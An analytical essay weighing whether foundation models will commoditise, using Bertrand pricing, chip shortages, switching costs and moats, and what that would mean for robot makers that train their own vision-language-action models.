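# Will AI models become a commodity, and what that would mean for robotics companies that build their own

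## What the model layer is and what it would mean for it to commoditise

Foundation models are large AI models that companies train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The best known are language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. Several companies now sell language models of similar ability, and their prices have fallen quickly. Robots need software that can interpret a scene, follow an instruction and move a body, and a foundation model can do some or all of that work. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, and Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid and four-legged robots, train their own models. Figure ended a partnership with OpenAI in 2025 to do so. Other robot makers license a model or adapt one that anybody can download. If language models are becoming cheap and alike, Figure and Unitree may be spending heavily on something they could soon buy for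 very little. But the spending may be justified if the models that move robots turn out to be a different kind of product.

### The layers of the AI industry

*AI Is a 5-Layer Cake* (Huang, 2026) divides the AI industry into five layers. From bottom to top, they are energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Infrastructure is the land, buildings, cooling and networks that turn tens of thousands of processors into one machine, and applications are the products people use. The model layer consists of the companies that train models and sell access to them, either by subscription or through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and charges the customer by use.

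Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia and has a financial interest in cheap models, writes that more people built applications and demand for chips rose after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model for anyone to use. Economists call two products complements when one becomes more valuable as the other gets cheaper or more plentiful. Chips and models are complements, and so are robot bodies and robot models.

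Huang classifies a humanoid robot as an application with a body. On that reading, a robot maker is a customer of the model layer, and one that trains its own model has integrated vertically by making in-house something it could have bought.

The model layer could commoditise while the companies that now lead it prosper by selling other products. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur expect selling plain model access to become a poor business, but they think OpenAI and Anthropic will probably avoid the problem by selling products built on their models, such as the coding assistant Claude Code.

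### Value created and value captured

Narayanan and Kapur also separate the value a technology creates from the share its sellers keep. Suppose a packing robot saves a warehouse $60,000 a year in wages. Owning and maintaining the robot's body costs $25,000 a year, and the computation to run its model costs $3,000. The robot creates $32,000 of value a year, however the warehouse and the sellers divide it.

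If only one company's model can do the packing, and many firms make suitable bodies, the model's owner can charge close to $35,000 a year and keep nearly all of the $32,000. If four companies sell models that pack equally well, they will undercut one another until the price falls to about $3,000. The robot still saves the same wages, but the $32,000 now goes to the warehouse, or to the robot maker if rivals find its body hard to copy.

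A model supplier has to recover more than its running costs. If one of the four suppliers charges $3,200 and serves 100,000 robots, it collects $20 million a year above its running costs. If it spent $200 million on training the model, it needs ten years to earn that back, and a better model will have replaced this one long before then.

### Four signs of a commodity

A product commoditises when buyers come to treat rival versions as interchangeable and choose on price, which leaves sellers earning little above cost. People outside the firms can see four signs of this.

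One part of commoditisation is that buyers see the products as equivalent. Narayanan and Kapur argue that language models already come close to this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all stayed at the frontier, and customers can see on hundreds of public benchmarks how close their scores are. Apple, by contrast, avoids competing on measurable specifications and sustains high margins. But equivalence depends on the buyer's task, since two models can score the same on a coding test even if only one can stack blocks with a robot arm.

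Switching suppliers also has to be cheap. A customer who reaches a model through an API can use routing software to send the same requests to another supplier, and Narayanan and Kapur judge the cost of doing so to be minimal. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. In its mathematical model of the market, a firm that builds an application on one family of AI models becomes better at adapting that family. This lowers the cost of staying, so the original supplier can keep a customer that a newcomer would otherwise win. The result is derived from assumptions, not measured, and the effect weakens when the customer can apply its experience to the next model.

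Price is the most visible sign of commoditisation. Sellers of identical goods gain by undercutting one another, so in a commodity market the price falls towards marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. A falling price alone does not show that this is happening, because costs may be falling too. Suppose a language model supplier charges $10 for a million tokens (fragments of words) that cost $5 to produce, a gross margin of 50%. A year later it charges $2, and better chips and software have cut the cost to 50 cents. The price has dropped by 80%, but the gross margin has risen to 75%. If the price had fallen only to $6 while the cost stayed at $5, the gross margin would have shrunk to about 17%, which would have been better evidence of commoditisation. Narayanan and Kapur expect margins to be squeezed, but they do not base this on falling token prices. Lower prices may increase use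 enough to leave suppliers better off. Prices below cost are not proof either, since a supplier may be accepting losses to win customers.

The last sign of commoditisation is that leads are short. A supplier that stays a year ahead can charge more during that year, but a lead of a few weeks is worth little to a customer who needs a month to test a new model. Narayanan and Kapur observe that the main advances in building language models have spread among the leading companies almost in lockstep. The case is less clear when a supplier loses first place and regains it every few months, because customers who always want the best model may keep paying extra for it even though no version stays ahead for long.

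### How a robot model works

A robot model is a foundation model that turns camera images, sensor readings and instructions into movements. Language models were first used in robotics as planners. In 2022, Google researchers showed with a system called SayCan that a language model could break the job of cleaning up a spill into steps such as fetching a rag (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). Other software had to turn each step into motion. A year later, Google researchers took a model that already handled images and text and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The result, RT-2, was the first vision-language-action model. It took a camera image and a written instruction and produced a string of numbers that gave the position and rotation of the gripper at the end of the robot's arm.

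The demonstrations usually come from teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot by remote control. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer says that somebody guides the robot through a task hundreds of times, and engineers then train a model on the recordings. Each recording pairs the camera images with the command the operator gave at that moment. Training adjusts the model until it produces much the same command when given the same images and instruction. On the job, the robot takes a new image, the model computes the next short movement, the motors carry it out, and the cycle repeats.

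This cycle has to run fast. The largest version of RT-2, with 55 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), needed four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second. According to Gradient Flow's *Foundation Models in Robotics*, a robot cannot stop for even 300 milliseconds in the middle of a delicate task. A small model runs quickly but has far less general knowledge, so many designers pair a large, slow model with a small, fast one.

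Figure's *Helix*, from February 2025, is a well-documented example. Its slow half is a ready-made vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, whose weights anyone may download. Seven to nine times a second, it condenses what matters for the task from the camera image, the position of the wrists and fingers, and the instruction into one list of numbers. The fast half has 80 million parameters. It combines the latest list with fresh images and sends commands 200 times a second for 35 separate movements of the fingers, wrists, torso and head, so the robot can correct a slipping grip without waiting for the slow half's next update.

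Figure trained the two halves together on about 500 hours of teleoperated recordings. The recordings had no written instructions, so Figure used another vision-language model to write, for each clip, the instruction that would have led to it. Both halves run on chips inside the robot. Figure has since released Helix 2.5. According to *Гуманоидный робот впервые заходит в незнакомый дом и сразу начинает работать* (Jin, 2026), it can do household tasks without prior training on the particular home. *GR00T N1* (2025), an open Nvidia model for humanoid robots, is also divided into a slow half and a fast half.

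### Why "the model" means two things

A robot maker considering whether to build its own model therefore has two products to evaluate. One is a general model that interprets scenes and language and decides what to do. The other is a control model that turns that decision into movement.

Google DeepMind offers the planning model and the control model separately. In its 2025 system, the planner gives the control model an instruction in ordinary language for each step (Google DeepMind, 2025). The planner can also call any outside function to carry out the task (Byrne and Xia, 2025), which leaves room for another company's control model. When Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, any developer could use the planner, but only early-access partners could use the control models (Parada, 2026).

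The link between the planner and the control model affects how hard it is to replace the planner. If the planner sends plain sentences, a robot maker could in principle replace it without changing the control model. In Helix the link is a list of numbers that works only between two halves trained together, so a new slow half would require new training.

One of the two products could commoditise without the other. In 2025 Figure got its general model for free, but it needed 500 hours of recordings and a team to train its control model. If that pattern holds, cheap general models would help a company that builds its own control model, because the two are complements. Control models might instead become free and plentiful, as Nvidia's already is, while only one or two companies sell a general model good enough to plan long, untidy jobs. A robot maker that had spent its money on control would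 then have built something available for free, and would still have to pay for an expensive general model.

General models may also take over control, but *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) found that they mostly failed when they had to drive a robot directly. The best completed 5.5% of a set of simulated kitchen tasks with a robot arm. Real-time control of a legged robot needs about 83 commands a second, and the models managed one every few seconds. They did far better when they supervised a trained control model, although the pair still did somewhat worse than the control model alone.

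Two months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, gave it direct control of simulated robot arms on the 42 tasks of a benchmark called RoboDojo. Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 attempts, a higher rate than any of the 40 specialised models on the public leaderboard, the best of which reached 19.3%. Its results varied widely by task. It succeeded in 60% of attempts at arranging digits into the largest number, where no specialised model passed 5%, but in only 4% of attempts at precision tasks, where the best specialised model reached 20%.

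By 23 November, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranked the language models GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 first and second on its index of robot control, ahead of every dedicated model. But they are still slow and expensive. On real robots, the top language model completed one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success took about 30 minutes and $115 in tokens. Playground calculates that these figures would fall to about 3 minutes and $12 if progress continued for another year at the pace since September, though that extrapolates from less than three months of results. Walking is even harder. In Galbot's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a 30-second walk took 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours, and the researchers had to pause the simulation during every call.

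Dexterity lags too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on controlling a simulated Unitree humanoid in ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and never missed a note on a toy piano, but no model got any laundry into the washing machine. For now, language models work best in combination with specialised control models. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports the strongest results, at the highest cost, when Astra studied demonstrations and then reviewed and corrected the movements that a specialised control model proposed.

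If general models do take over robot control, pricing power in robot control will depend on the market for general models. Early results are mixed on whether these models perform similarly at this work. In September, Zhang and colleagues measured a 25-fold gap between Astra and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, on the same tasks. In October, according to 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28% on a different benchmark and Astra scored 75.99%, and both trailed a dedicated control model on complex actions such as pouring and opening doors.

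Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Williams that one large model could eventually do both the reasoning and the movement, but Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubted it because Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes. Williams adds that Astra is also far too large to run on board a robot, so a robot would probably still need a small model of its own in case the internet connection fails.

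## The case that language models will become interchangeable

People have doubted for years that the makers of language models can keep charging much more than it costs to run them. In April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated an internal document titled "We Have No Moat", according to Fortune (2023). A moat is the investor Warren Buffett's word for a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text a month later in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, though they disagreed with it. Sernau argued that outsiders working with freely available models were solving in weeks, for a few hundred dollars, problems that Google was still struggling with, and that few customers would pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good.

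Sernau expected open models to eventually surpass Google's and OpenAI's. They have not, although *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) still describes the gap as narrow. Narayanan and Kapur's argument is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on open models taking the lead. It would hold even if only two or three companies sold language models, provided customers saw little difference between them.

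### Why two identical sellers end up charging cost

The theory behind their argument is the Bertrand paradox. Suppose two companies, A and B, sell inference, which means running a trained model to answer customers' requests. Their models are identical, and each company spends $2 to produce a batch of a million tokens. Customers together buy a million batches a day and always choose the cheaper seller. If both companies charge $10 a batch, they split the market, and each makes a profit of $8 a batch on 500,000 batches, or $4 million a day.

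Now A cuts its price to $9.90. Every customer moves to A, which earns $7.90 a batch on a million batches, or $7.9 million a day, and B earns nothing. B can win the whole market back by charging $9.80, and A can then go lower. The same reasoning applies at any price above $2, because a tiny cut gives up almost nothing per batch and doubles the number of batches sold. When both charge $2.10, each earns $50,000 a day, but a company that cut to $2.09 would earn $90,000.

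Price cutting stops at $2, because a company would lose money on every batch if it charged less and lose all its customers if it charged more. Economists call this result a paradox because a single competitor is enough to eliminate the profit.

Training costs do not affect the price, because each company has already spent that money. But neither company earns anything towards its next model, and if B gives up, A can charge $10 again. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *How will OpenAI compete?*, points to chip manufacturing, where the cost of a leading factory doubled every four years and the number of companies at the cutting edge fell from dozens to one. So prices stay near cost only if at least two companies keep funding models that do not earn back their training costs. Evans says some might, because several of them will use their models to power other, more distinctive businesses,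 and Google and Meta can fund training from existing profits.

### Does the sale of tokens fit the theory?

Narayanan and Kapur accept that real markets rarely behave like Bertrand's model, but they see an "unusually pure version" of the paradox's conditions in inference. The five conditions they name are similar models, similar costs, no protection from distant competitors, prices that sellers can change freely, and low switching costs.

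The leading models have remained fairly similar. In February 2026 Evans counted about half a dozen organisations with competitive models, which overtook one another every few weeks. Evans knew of no mechanism that would give one of them a lead the others could never match. Microsoft had such a mechanism in Windows, where users attracted developers and developers attracted users. In February Meta was among the companies that had fallen behind, but in July Evans reported in *Ways to think about token pricing* that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had both brought their companies back onto the leaderboards within six months.

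Further from the frontier, models are not interchangeable. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. If buyers had seen all the models as identical, the cheapest would have taken nearly everything. But the study compared models of very different quality, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if OpenAI undercut Anthropic on a model of the same class. It suggests two markets, with closed models doing the valuable work and open models doing cheap work in bulk. Narayanan and Kapur expect the open-model market to grow, because a growing number of tasks do not need a frontier model.

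The evidence that rivals have similar training costs is mixed. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found no statistically significant difference between what American and Chinese companies paid for training computation, with averages of about $2.25 and $2.41 per billion billion operations. But the companies used very different amounts of computation. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost about $340 million to train and DeepSeek-V3 about $5.4 million, a 63-fold gap. The two models were not equally capable, and the DeepSeek figure excludes research done before the final training run. Still, the gap is too wide to support the claim that rivals spend similar amounts on training.

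The relevant cost in Bertrand's result, however, is that of serving each request. If A could produce a batch for $2 and B needed $3, A would charge just under $3, take every customer and keep almost $1 on each batch. A supplier with a cheaper way of running its model can therefore profit until its rivals copy the method.

Distance does little to protect model providers from competition, because a data centre can serve customers almost anywhere, unlike a railway, which may be the only line in its valley. Governments could still put up barriers between countries. *12 July 2026* (Evans, 2026) says that, according to Reuters, Beijing was considering export controls on open-source models, and adds that people close to Donald Trump had floated regulating them too.

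A shortage of chips protects companies from price competition better than distance does. Suppose A and B each have enough chips for only 600,000 of the million daily batches. If A charges $2.10, B no longer has to match it. B can charge $10 a batch for the 400,000 batches that A cannot serve, assuming those customers would pay it, and earn $3.2 million a day instead of the $50,000 it would earn by matching A. Prices would therefore stay well above cost for as long as chips were scarce. In July 2026 Evans described a shortage of this kind and expected it to ease as a trillion dollars or more of new data centres came into use. Narayanan and Kapur also treat the shortage as temporary, but none of the three can say how long it will last.

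Little stops a supplier from changing its prices. In May 2024 DeepSeek began selling a model at 14 cents per million input tokens. That month OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5, down from $30 for GPT-4, and GPT-4o mini soon followed at 15 cents. Du finds a statistical break in the trend of token prices at that point and attributes it to competition. But cheaper ways of running models arrived at the same time, and Du's test cannot separate the two causes. Narayanan and Kapur think AI companies are very unlikely to agree to keep prices high, as railways and utilities sometimes did, because customers would switch to slightly weaker models from other companies.

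Switching costs are the least settled of the five conditions. Bertrand's theory leaves them out. If leaving A cost a customer the equivalent of $1 per batch, A could charge almost $3 while B charged $2, and nobody would switch. *Contested Ground* (2025) found that business customers were using several suppliers at once, probably because they had been locked in to earlier technologies. Using several suppliers keeps switching costs low. According to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), routing software may lower them further, but some products depend on one model's features, on how much text it can take in at once, or on custom training done for the product. The companies that make these products cannot simply send their requests to another model.

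### How capability spreads between companies

One way rivals can catch up with a better model is by using published methods. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, because it sends each token to a few specialised parts of the model. It also does much of its arithmetic with less precise numbers, which need less memory. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) points out that public technical reports describe both techniques, and that some of the methods DeepSeek used originally came from American researchers. Any competent team can adopt these techniques. A company that publishes its own cheaper way to run models gives up the cost advantage that would have let it undercut its competitors.

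Knowledge also spreads when staff change employers. Sernau wrote that researchers left Google for rivals so regularly that the company should assume the rivals knew everything it knew. Employers can sue over this, but people still move in large numbers. Evans reports that, according to Apple's legal complaint, more than 400 former Apple engineers are at OpenAI.

Open weights save a newcomer the most work, because the finished model is there to download. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, within a week of its launch. According to Sernau's timeline, Stanford researchers had trained it to follow instructions ten days after the leak, and soon anyone could repeat their work within hours on one consumer graphics card. This was done with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of numbers to adjust them. By August 2026 there were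 more than 150,000 published adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, according to a Hugging Face count that Xu and colleagues cite. But publishers can stop releasing weights. Meta gave away its Llama models through 2025, then released Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights.

In distillation, a company collects a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This works even when the stronger model's weights are secret. The company avoids the great expense that the stronger model's maker incurred in finding out how to get good answers, because it only has to imitate examples of them.

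An early case was Vicuna, a chatbot that researchers from several universities released in March 2023. OpenAI restricted the use of answers from its API, so the researchers used conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted on a public website. Training LLaMA on these conversations cost about $300. In their tests, which GPT-4 judged, Vicuna came close to Google's chatbot Bard. Sernau thought the test suspect but accepted that the model was much better than earlier versions of LLaMA.

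Suppliers can make distillation harder by forbidding it in their contracts, blocking accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions, and hiding the reasoning behind answers. They cannot rule it out, because they have to show the answers they sell. Distillation also requires a stronger model to copy, so it shortens the leader's head start without putting the follower in front.

### How an open model limits the price of a closed one

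An open model can hold down a closed model's price without taking any of its customers. Suppose several companies host an open model and sell access for $1 per million tokens, about what it costs them to run. A customer of a closed model values its better quality at $3 per million tokens, and switching to the open model would cost the customer the equivalent of another 50 cents. The closed supplier can then charge up to $4.50. If a new open model halves the quality gap, the extra quality is worth only $1.50 and the limit drops to $3. If the closed supplier charges more than that, it has to cut its price, and the customer stays if it does so in time.

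*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument from bargaining theory. A believable alternative weakens the closed supplier's position "even at zero market share". The paper cites industry reports that DeepSeek has set the level of API prices in China since early 2025, including for customers who never used it. Companies with heavy, steady demand can also run an open model themselves. The paper estimates that a suitable server for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model costs roughly $15,000 a month. A company that pays a closed supplier $40,000 a month for work Llama could do just as well has a strong reason to ask for a discount.

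The limit is tighter when the open model is better at the task. In early 2025 DeepSeek's R1, an open model that works through problems step by step, sold at 55 cents per million input tokens, while OpenAI's comparable o1 cost $15. Du takes the difference as proof that o1's price came from market power, since nobody could profitably sell such a model at 55 cents if it were inherently expensive to run. That is a reasonable inference, though DeepSeek may have had lower costs than OpenAI or accepted losses. In the next quarter, however, the price Du records for reasoning models was back at $10, after new closed models came out that the open alternative did not yet match.

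Large price gaps persist between models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* quotes a developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek. The higher price may be justified, because for a programmer who costs $80 an hour, the more expensive model pays for itself if it saves about seven more minutes in each hour. Closed models still take about 96% of revenue, which Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* attributes to suppliers locking in developers. The price gap in coding could therefore reflect both better quality and the trouble of switching.

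### Can thin margins pay for the data centres?

AI companies could accept thin margins and make up for them in volume, but Narayanan and Kapur calculate that this would take trillions of dollars in annual revenue. They start from estimates that companies will invest $4–8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. Goldman Sachs projects about $7.6 trillion for 2026 to 2031 (Tews 2026, *AI Infrastructure Is a New Asset Class*). To recover $4 trillion in five years, the industry needs a profit of $800 billion a year, which at a net margin of 5% requires $16 trillion of annual revenue. Recovering $8 trillion requires $32 trillion a year, about a quarter of what the world now produces.

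The calculation is right only if the 5% is what remains before paying for the data centres, and that is a very low figure. Net margin normally means what is left after every cost, including depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment wearing out. Narayanan and Kapur compare their 5% with the 2–4% that airlines earn after accounting for that year's wear on their aircraft. An AI company with a 5% net margin would likewise already be recovering the cost of its data centres, and the 5% would come on top. If 40 cents of each dollar remained before paying for the data centres, the industry would need $2–4 trillion a year in revenue.

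Other estimates are also much lower. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that a 10% return on about $5 trillion would take $650 billion of revenue a year, which would not recover the investment within five years. The consultancy Bain expects AI companies to fall about $800 billion a year short of the revenue they need by 2030. Kshirsagar and Chen (2025), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, raise that shortfall to more than $1.5 trillion because they think the chips last one to three years, not the five or six that companies assume in their accounts.

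Those are still enormous sums. But the $16–32 trillion figure comes mostly from the 5% margin, and the two sides disagree about whether margins will be that thin. The calculation shows that high volume would not make up for collapsed margins, but it gives no independent reason to think margins will collapse.

### Was it competition or regulation?

Narayanan and Kapur also argue from history, noting that the owners of railways, power grids and telephone networks kept little of the value they created. Their Princeton colleague Mihir Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, agrees about the outcome but attributes much of it to regulation. Seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of American railway mileage by the early 1900s, so too much competition was hardly the railways' problem. The law made them charge by weight and distance rather than take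 a share of what a farmer's crop was worth. They also could not easily see which farms were doing well, and would have struggled to run farms themselves.

AI suppliers face none of these limits. For example, no regulator caps the price of a token. Kshirsagar adds that the large cloud companies can tell from the requests they receive which applications are growing, and that Microsoft and Google already sell applications that compete with their customers'. On this view, AI suppliers could capture far more of the value than railways did.

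Narayanan and Kapur reply that the disagreement over history is a reason to look at theory as well, and that Bertrand's result predicts thin margins whether or not anybody regulates prices. That is a fair answer as long as several companies keep competing, because a price cap makes no difference to a seller whose rivals already hold its price down to cost. If the frontier shrank to one company, or to two that did not undercut each other, customers would have neither competition nor regulation to protect them. Narayanan and Kapur think this unlikely, because it would take an unprecedented, sudden leap in one company's abilities. Kshirsagar is more worried, since Microsoft, Amazon and Google each have close ties to a leading model developer, and sees open-weight models as the main counterweight. The supply of those models depends on companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek continuing to give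 away models that are expensive to develop, and on Beijing continuing to let them.

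## The case that the leading model makers will keep their pricing power

Two companies selling AI models will compete away their profits only if each can serve every customer, customers see no difference between the models, and customers can switch easily. People who expect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to keep charging well above cost think at least one of these conditions will fail, because chips are scarce, small differences in quality are valuable, or customers will find some products hard to give up. Others expect one company to use AI to speed up its own research until rivals cannot catch up.

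### A shortage of chips

*AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that demand for tokens will exceed supply for the foreseeable future, so no leading model maker can serve the whole market alone and each can charge according to what the work is worth to the customer. It describes Anthropic turning business away in May 2026 by selling its coding assistant only with subscriptions of $100 a month or more and blocking some outside tools from using its models.

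The cost of producing tokens has fallen at the same time. Nvidia's GB300 chips cost about 70% more to own and run than the older H100, but they produced about 17 times as many tokens in SemiAnalysis's tests, which makes each token about 90% cheaper. In a competitive market, model makers would pass that saving on to customers. Nishball and colleagues estimate that Anthropic instead raised its gross margin on serving its models from 38% to more than 70% in a few months, although the data firm PitchBook (2026) puts the company's gross margin for the second quarter at about 44%.

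A chip shortage could benefit the owners of the chips rather than the labs. If an hour on one chip produces tokens that sell for $10, and a lab rents the chip for $3 an hour, the lab keeps $7. But other labs would want that $7 too, and their bids could push the rent up to nearly $10. Nishball and colleagues found that Nvidia and its manufacturer, TSMC, had barely raised their prices, and called this a strategic error by TSMC.

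SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), large labs and cloud companies had tied up nearly all new chips in contracts of up to five years. A lab that signed before rents rose keeps paying the lower rate until its contract ends.

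Narayanan and Kapur reply that shortages of this kind end. They cite estimates that investors in American railways earned about 15% a year up to 1860, while demand exceeded capacity. Capacity then caught up with demand, competition squeezed margins, and many of the companies went bankrupt. Chip rents have already gone through one such cycle. The index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to about $2.80 in late 2025, before on-demand chips sold out in February 2026.

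Some chip rents began to fall again in the autumn of 2026. SpaceX, which rents chips to Anthropic and Google, cut its price for small clusters from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older chips. 凤凰网 reports that contract rents for Nvidia's best chips fell 10% in November, which SemiAnalysis attributes to new supply rather than weak demand. JPMorgan estimated in June that manufacturers would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026.

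But the shortage is not over. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says that rents are still rising for large clusters with fast connections and falling only for those with fewer than about 5,000 chips. Musk benefits from high rents, but training a frontier model does take a large cluster. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports that November rents for the B200, another recent Nvidia chip, were still 28% higher than in May.

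Token prices fit the scarcity argument less well. By Parekh's figures, B200 rents rose 48% between late August and late November, while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. If the shortage were setting token prices, the two should have risen together. Anthropic may have been getting more tokens out of each chip, but a seller with more demand than it can serve has no need to pass that saving on to customers.

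Long contracts also become a burden when a shortage ends. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's prospectus, puts the company's commitments to pay for computing at roughly $800 billion. If computing rents fall, Anthropic will still owe the agreed price under its fixed contracts, while a newcomer can rent at the lower price. Some deals are more flexible; for example, either side can end the SpaceX leases with 90 days' notice.

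### Small differences in quality over long tasks

A small advantage in reliability can be worth a lot when a job has many steps. Suppose an AI agent needs 100 steps to change a piece of software, and one wrong step ruins the job. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes about 37% of its jobs (0.99^100), while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes about 90%.

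If a programmer redoes each failed job for $200, failures cost the customer an average of $127 per job with the weaker model and $19 with the better one, so the customer should be willing to pay up to $108 more per job for the better model. On a single-step job, the better model would be worth only $1.80 more, unless a mistake is expensive. If a payment to the wrong account costs $100,000, the better model is worth $900 more for that step.

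Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, forecast in June 2026 that differences in quality would split the market in two over the next five to ten years. Lambert thinks people who rely on coding agents will always pay more for the best model, and that the labs will sell it as one system of model, software and serving hardware that is very hard to copy. Lambert would already have paid $2,000 a month for the coding agents available then. The forecast has OpenAI and Anthropic, and probably Google, sharing this part of the market.

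Open models would supply the rest. Lambert expects separate companies to adapt and host them, each facing competition that pushes prices down to commodity levels. Businesses would pick a model that is good enough for a narrow job and keep it because setting it up costs so much. Lambert expects this second market to be worth more than OpenAI and Anthropic together, with the revenue spread across many firms.

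Lambert also expects the labs to delay API access to their best models, to save capacity for better-paying uses and make distillation harder. By late 2026 some labs were already restricting access. Tunguz writes in *The Great Segmentation* that Anthropic offers its strongest model, Mythos 5, only to trusted companies, and that OpenAI cut off the coding company Cursor in November after SpaceX bought it, citing earlier breaches of contract. A robot maker that planned to rent a frontier model might be unable to get access to the best ones at any price.

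The arithmetic overstates the premium if agents can catch their own mistakes. Suppose both agents use tests to find and fix nine in ten of their errors. The weaker model then completes 90% of its jobs and the better one 99%, and the difference is worth $17 a job instead of $108. But the gap widens again on longer jobs. Over 1,000 steps, with the same tests, the two models would again complete 37% and 90%. So the premium should last as long as customers keep giving agents longer jobs.

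It also depends on the next-best model being worse. If OpenAI and Anthropic both get 99.9% of steps right, competition between them could push the premium far below $108. Lambert's forecast holds only if the few leading labs differ in ways customers care about or avoid undercutting one another.

The evidence on the gap between open and closed models is mixed. In April, Lambert called it "surprising" that the lead of closed models had not grown, given how much more computing power their makers used, according to 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models mid 2026*. But Lambert found closed models more robust and more useful than open models with similar benchmark scores, which would justify a higher price despite the similar scores. Nishball and colleagues observed that the open model Kimi K2.6, at 95 cents per million input tokens, put very little pressure on the price of Anthropic's Opus, which costs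 $5 for the same amount.

Some business customers are starting to object to their bills. A consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that some open models were as good "without the price tag".

### Products that are hard to leave

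Narayanan and Kapur expect the labs to earn their profits from products, and those products will have to be hard to replace. Makers of business software have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, partly because replacing their products is disruptive. The labs now sell coding and office assistants, and in June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Tag, which it designed to work like an employee rather than a tool.

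A "digital worker" of this kind would learn how a company operates, and the company would lose that knowledge if it changed suppliers. The labs would also compete for wage budgets, which are far larger than software budgets. Narayanan and Kapur expect companies to resist digital workers more than any other AI product, for the same reasons.

Narayanan and Kapur compare four kinds of moat that could keep customers from leaving. Commercial moats already exist, because the labs sign customers to multi-year contracts with minimum spending and prepaid credits. But large buyers can insist on terms that let them leave, and regulators can easily see such contracts. Microsoft and Google have a stronger commercial moat than OpenAI and Anthropic, because only they can add an assistant to their own office software that customers already pay for.

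Model makers are at an early stage of making their products hard for customers to replace. A company that uses an assistant for a year builds up saved conversations, indexed documents, custom instructions and working routines, which it would have to rebuild with a new supplier even if the new model were just as good. OpenAI's Company Knowledge and Anthropic's Claude Cowork are attempts to create this kind of dependence. But most company records sit in systems from Salesforce, Workday and SAP, and if open standards let any agent work with those systems, a customer could still replace the lab's agent easily. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes lists becoming nearly impossible to replace as one of the hurdles Anthropic still has to clear.

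Labs do not yet have strong ecosystem moats, which form when each new user or developer makes a product more valuable to the others. OpenAI's store for customised chatbots failed, and Anthropic's plugins do little to keep customers. A lab could get a similar effect by training on its customers' private data, so that each customer improved the product for the next. Companies have been reluctant to allow this, but Narayanan and Kapur note that one customer in each industry, well rewarded for sharing its data, would be enough to start the process.

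Behavioural moats come from the habits and attachments of a product's users. The best evidence comes from individual users, whose protests forced OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o after withdrawing it. At work, people may lose the ability to do a job without AI as they become skilled with one supplier's tools. Buyers of work that is hard to judge, such as advice, also tend to stay with a name they trust.

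A lab whose customers cannot easily leave could charge for results, such as a fee for each customer complaint it resolves. Narayanan and Kapur think this is unlikely soon, because the labs cannot yet measure results well and both sides could cheat. A customer could put several problems into one complaint, and a supplier could close complaints without solving them.

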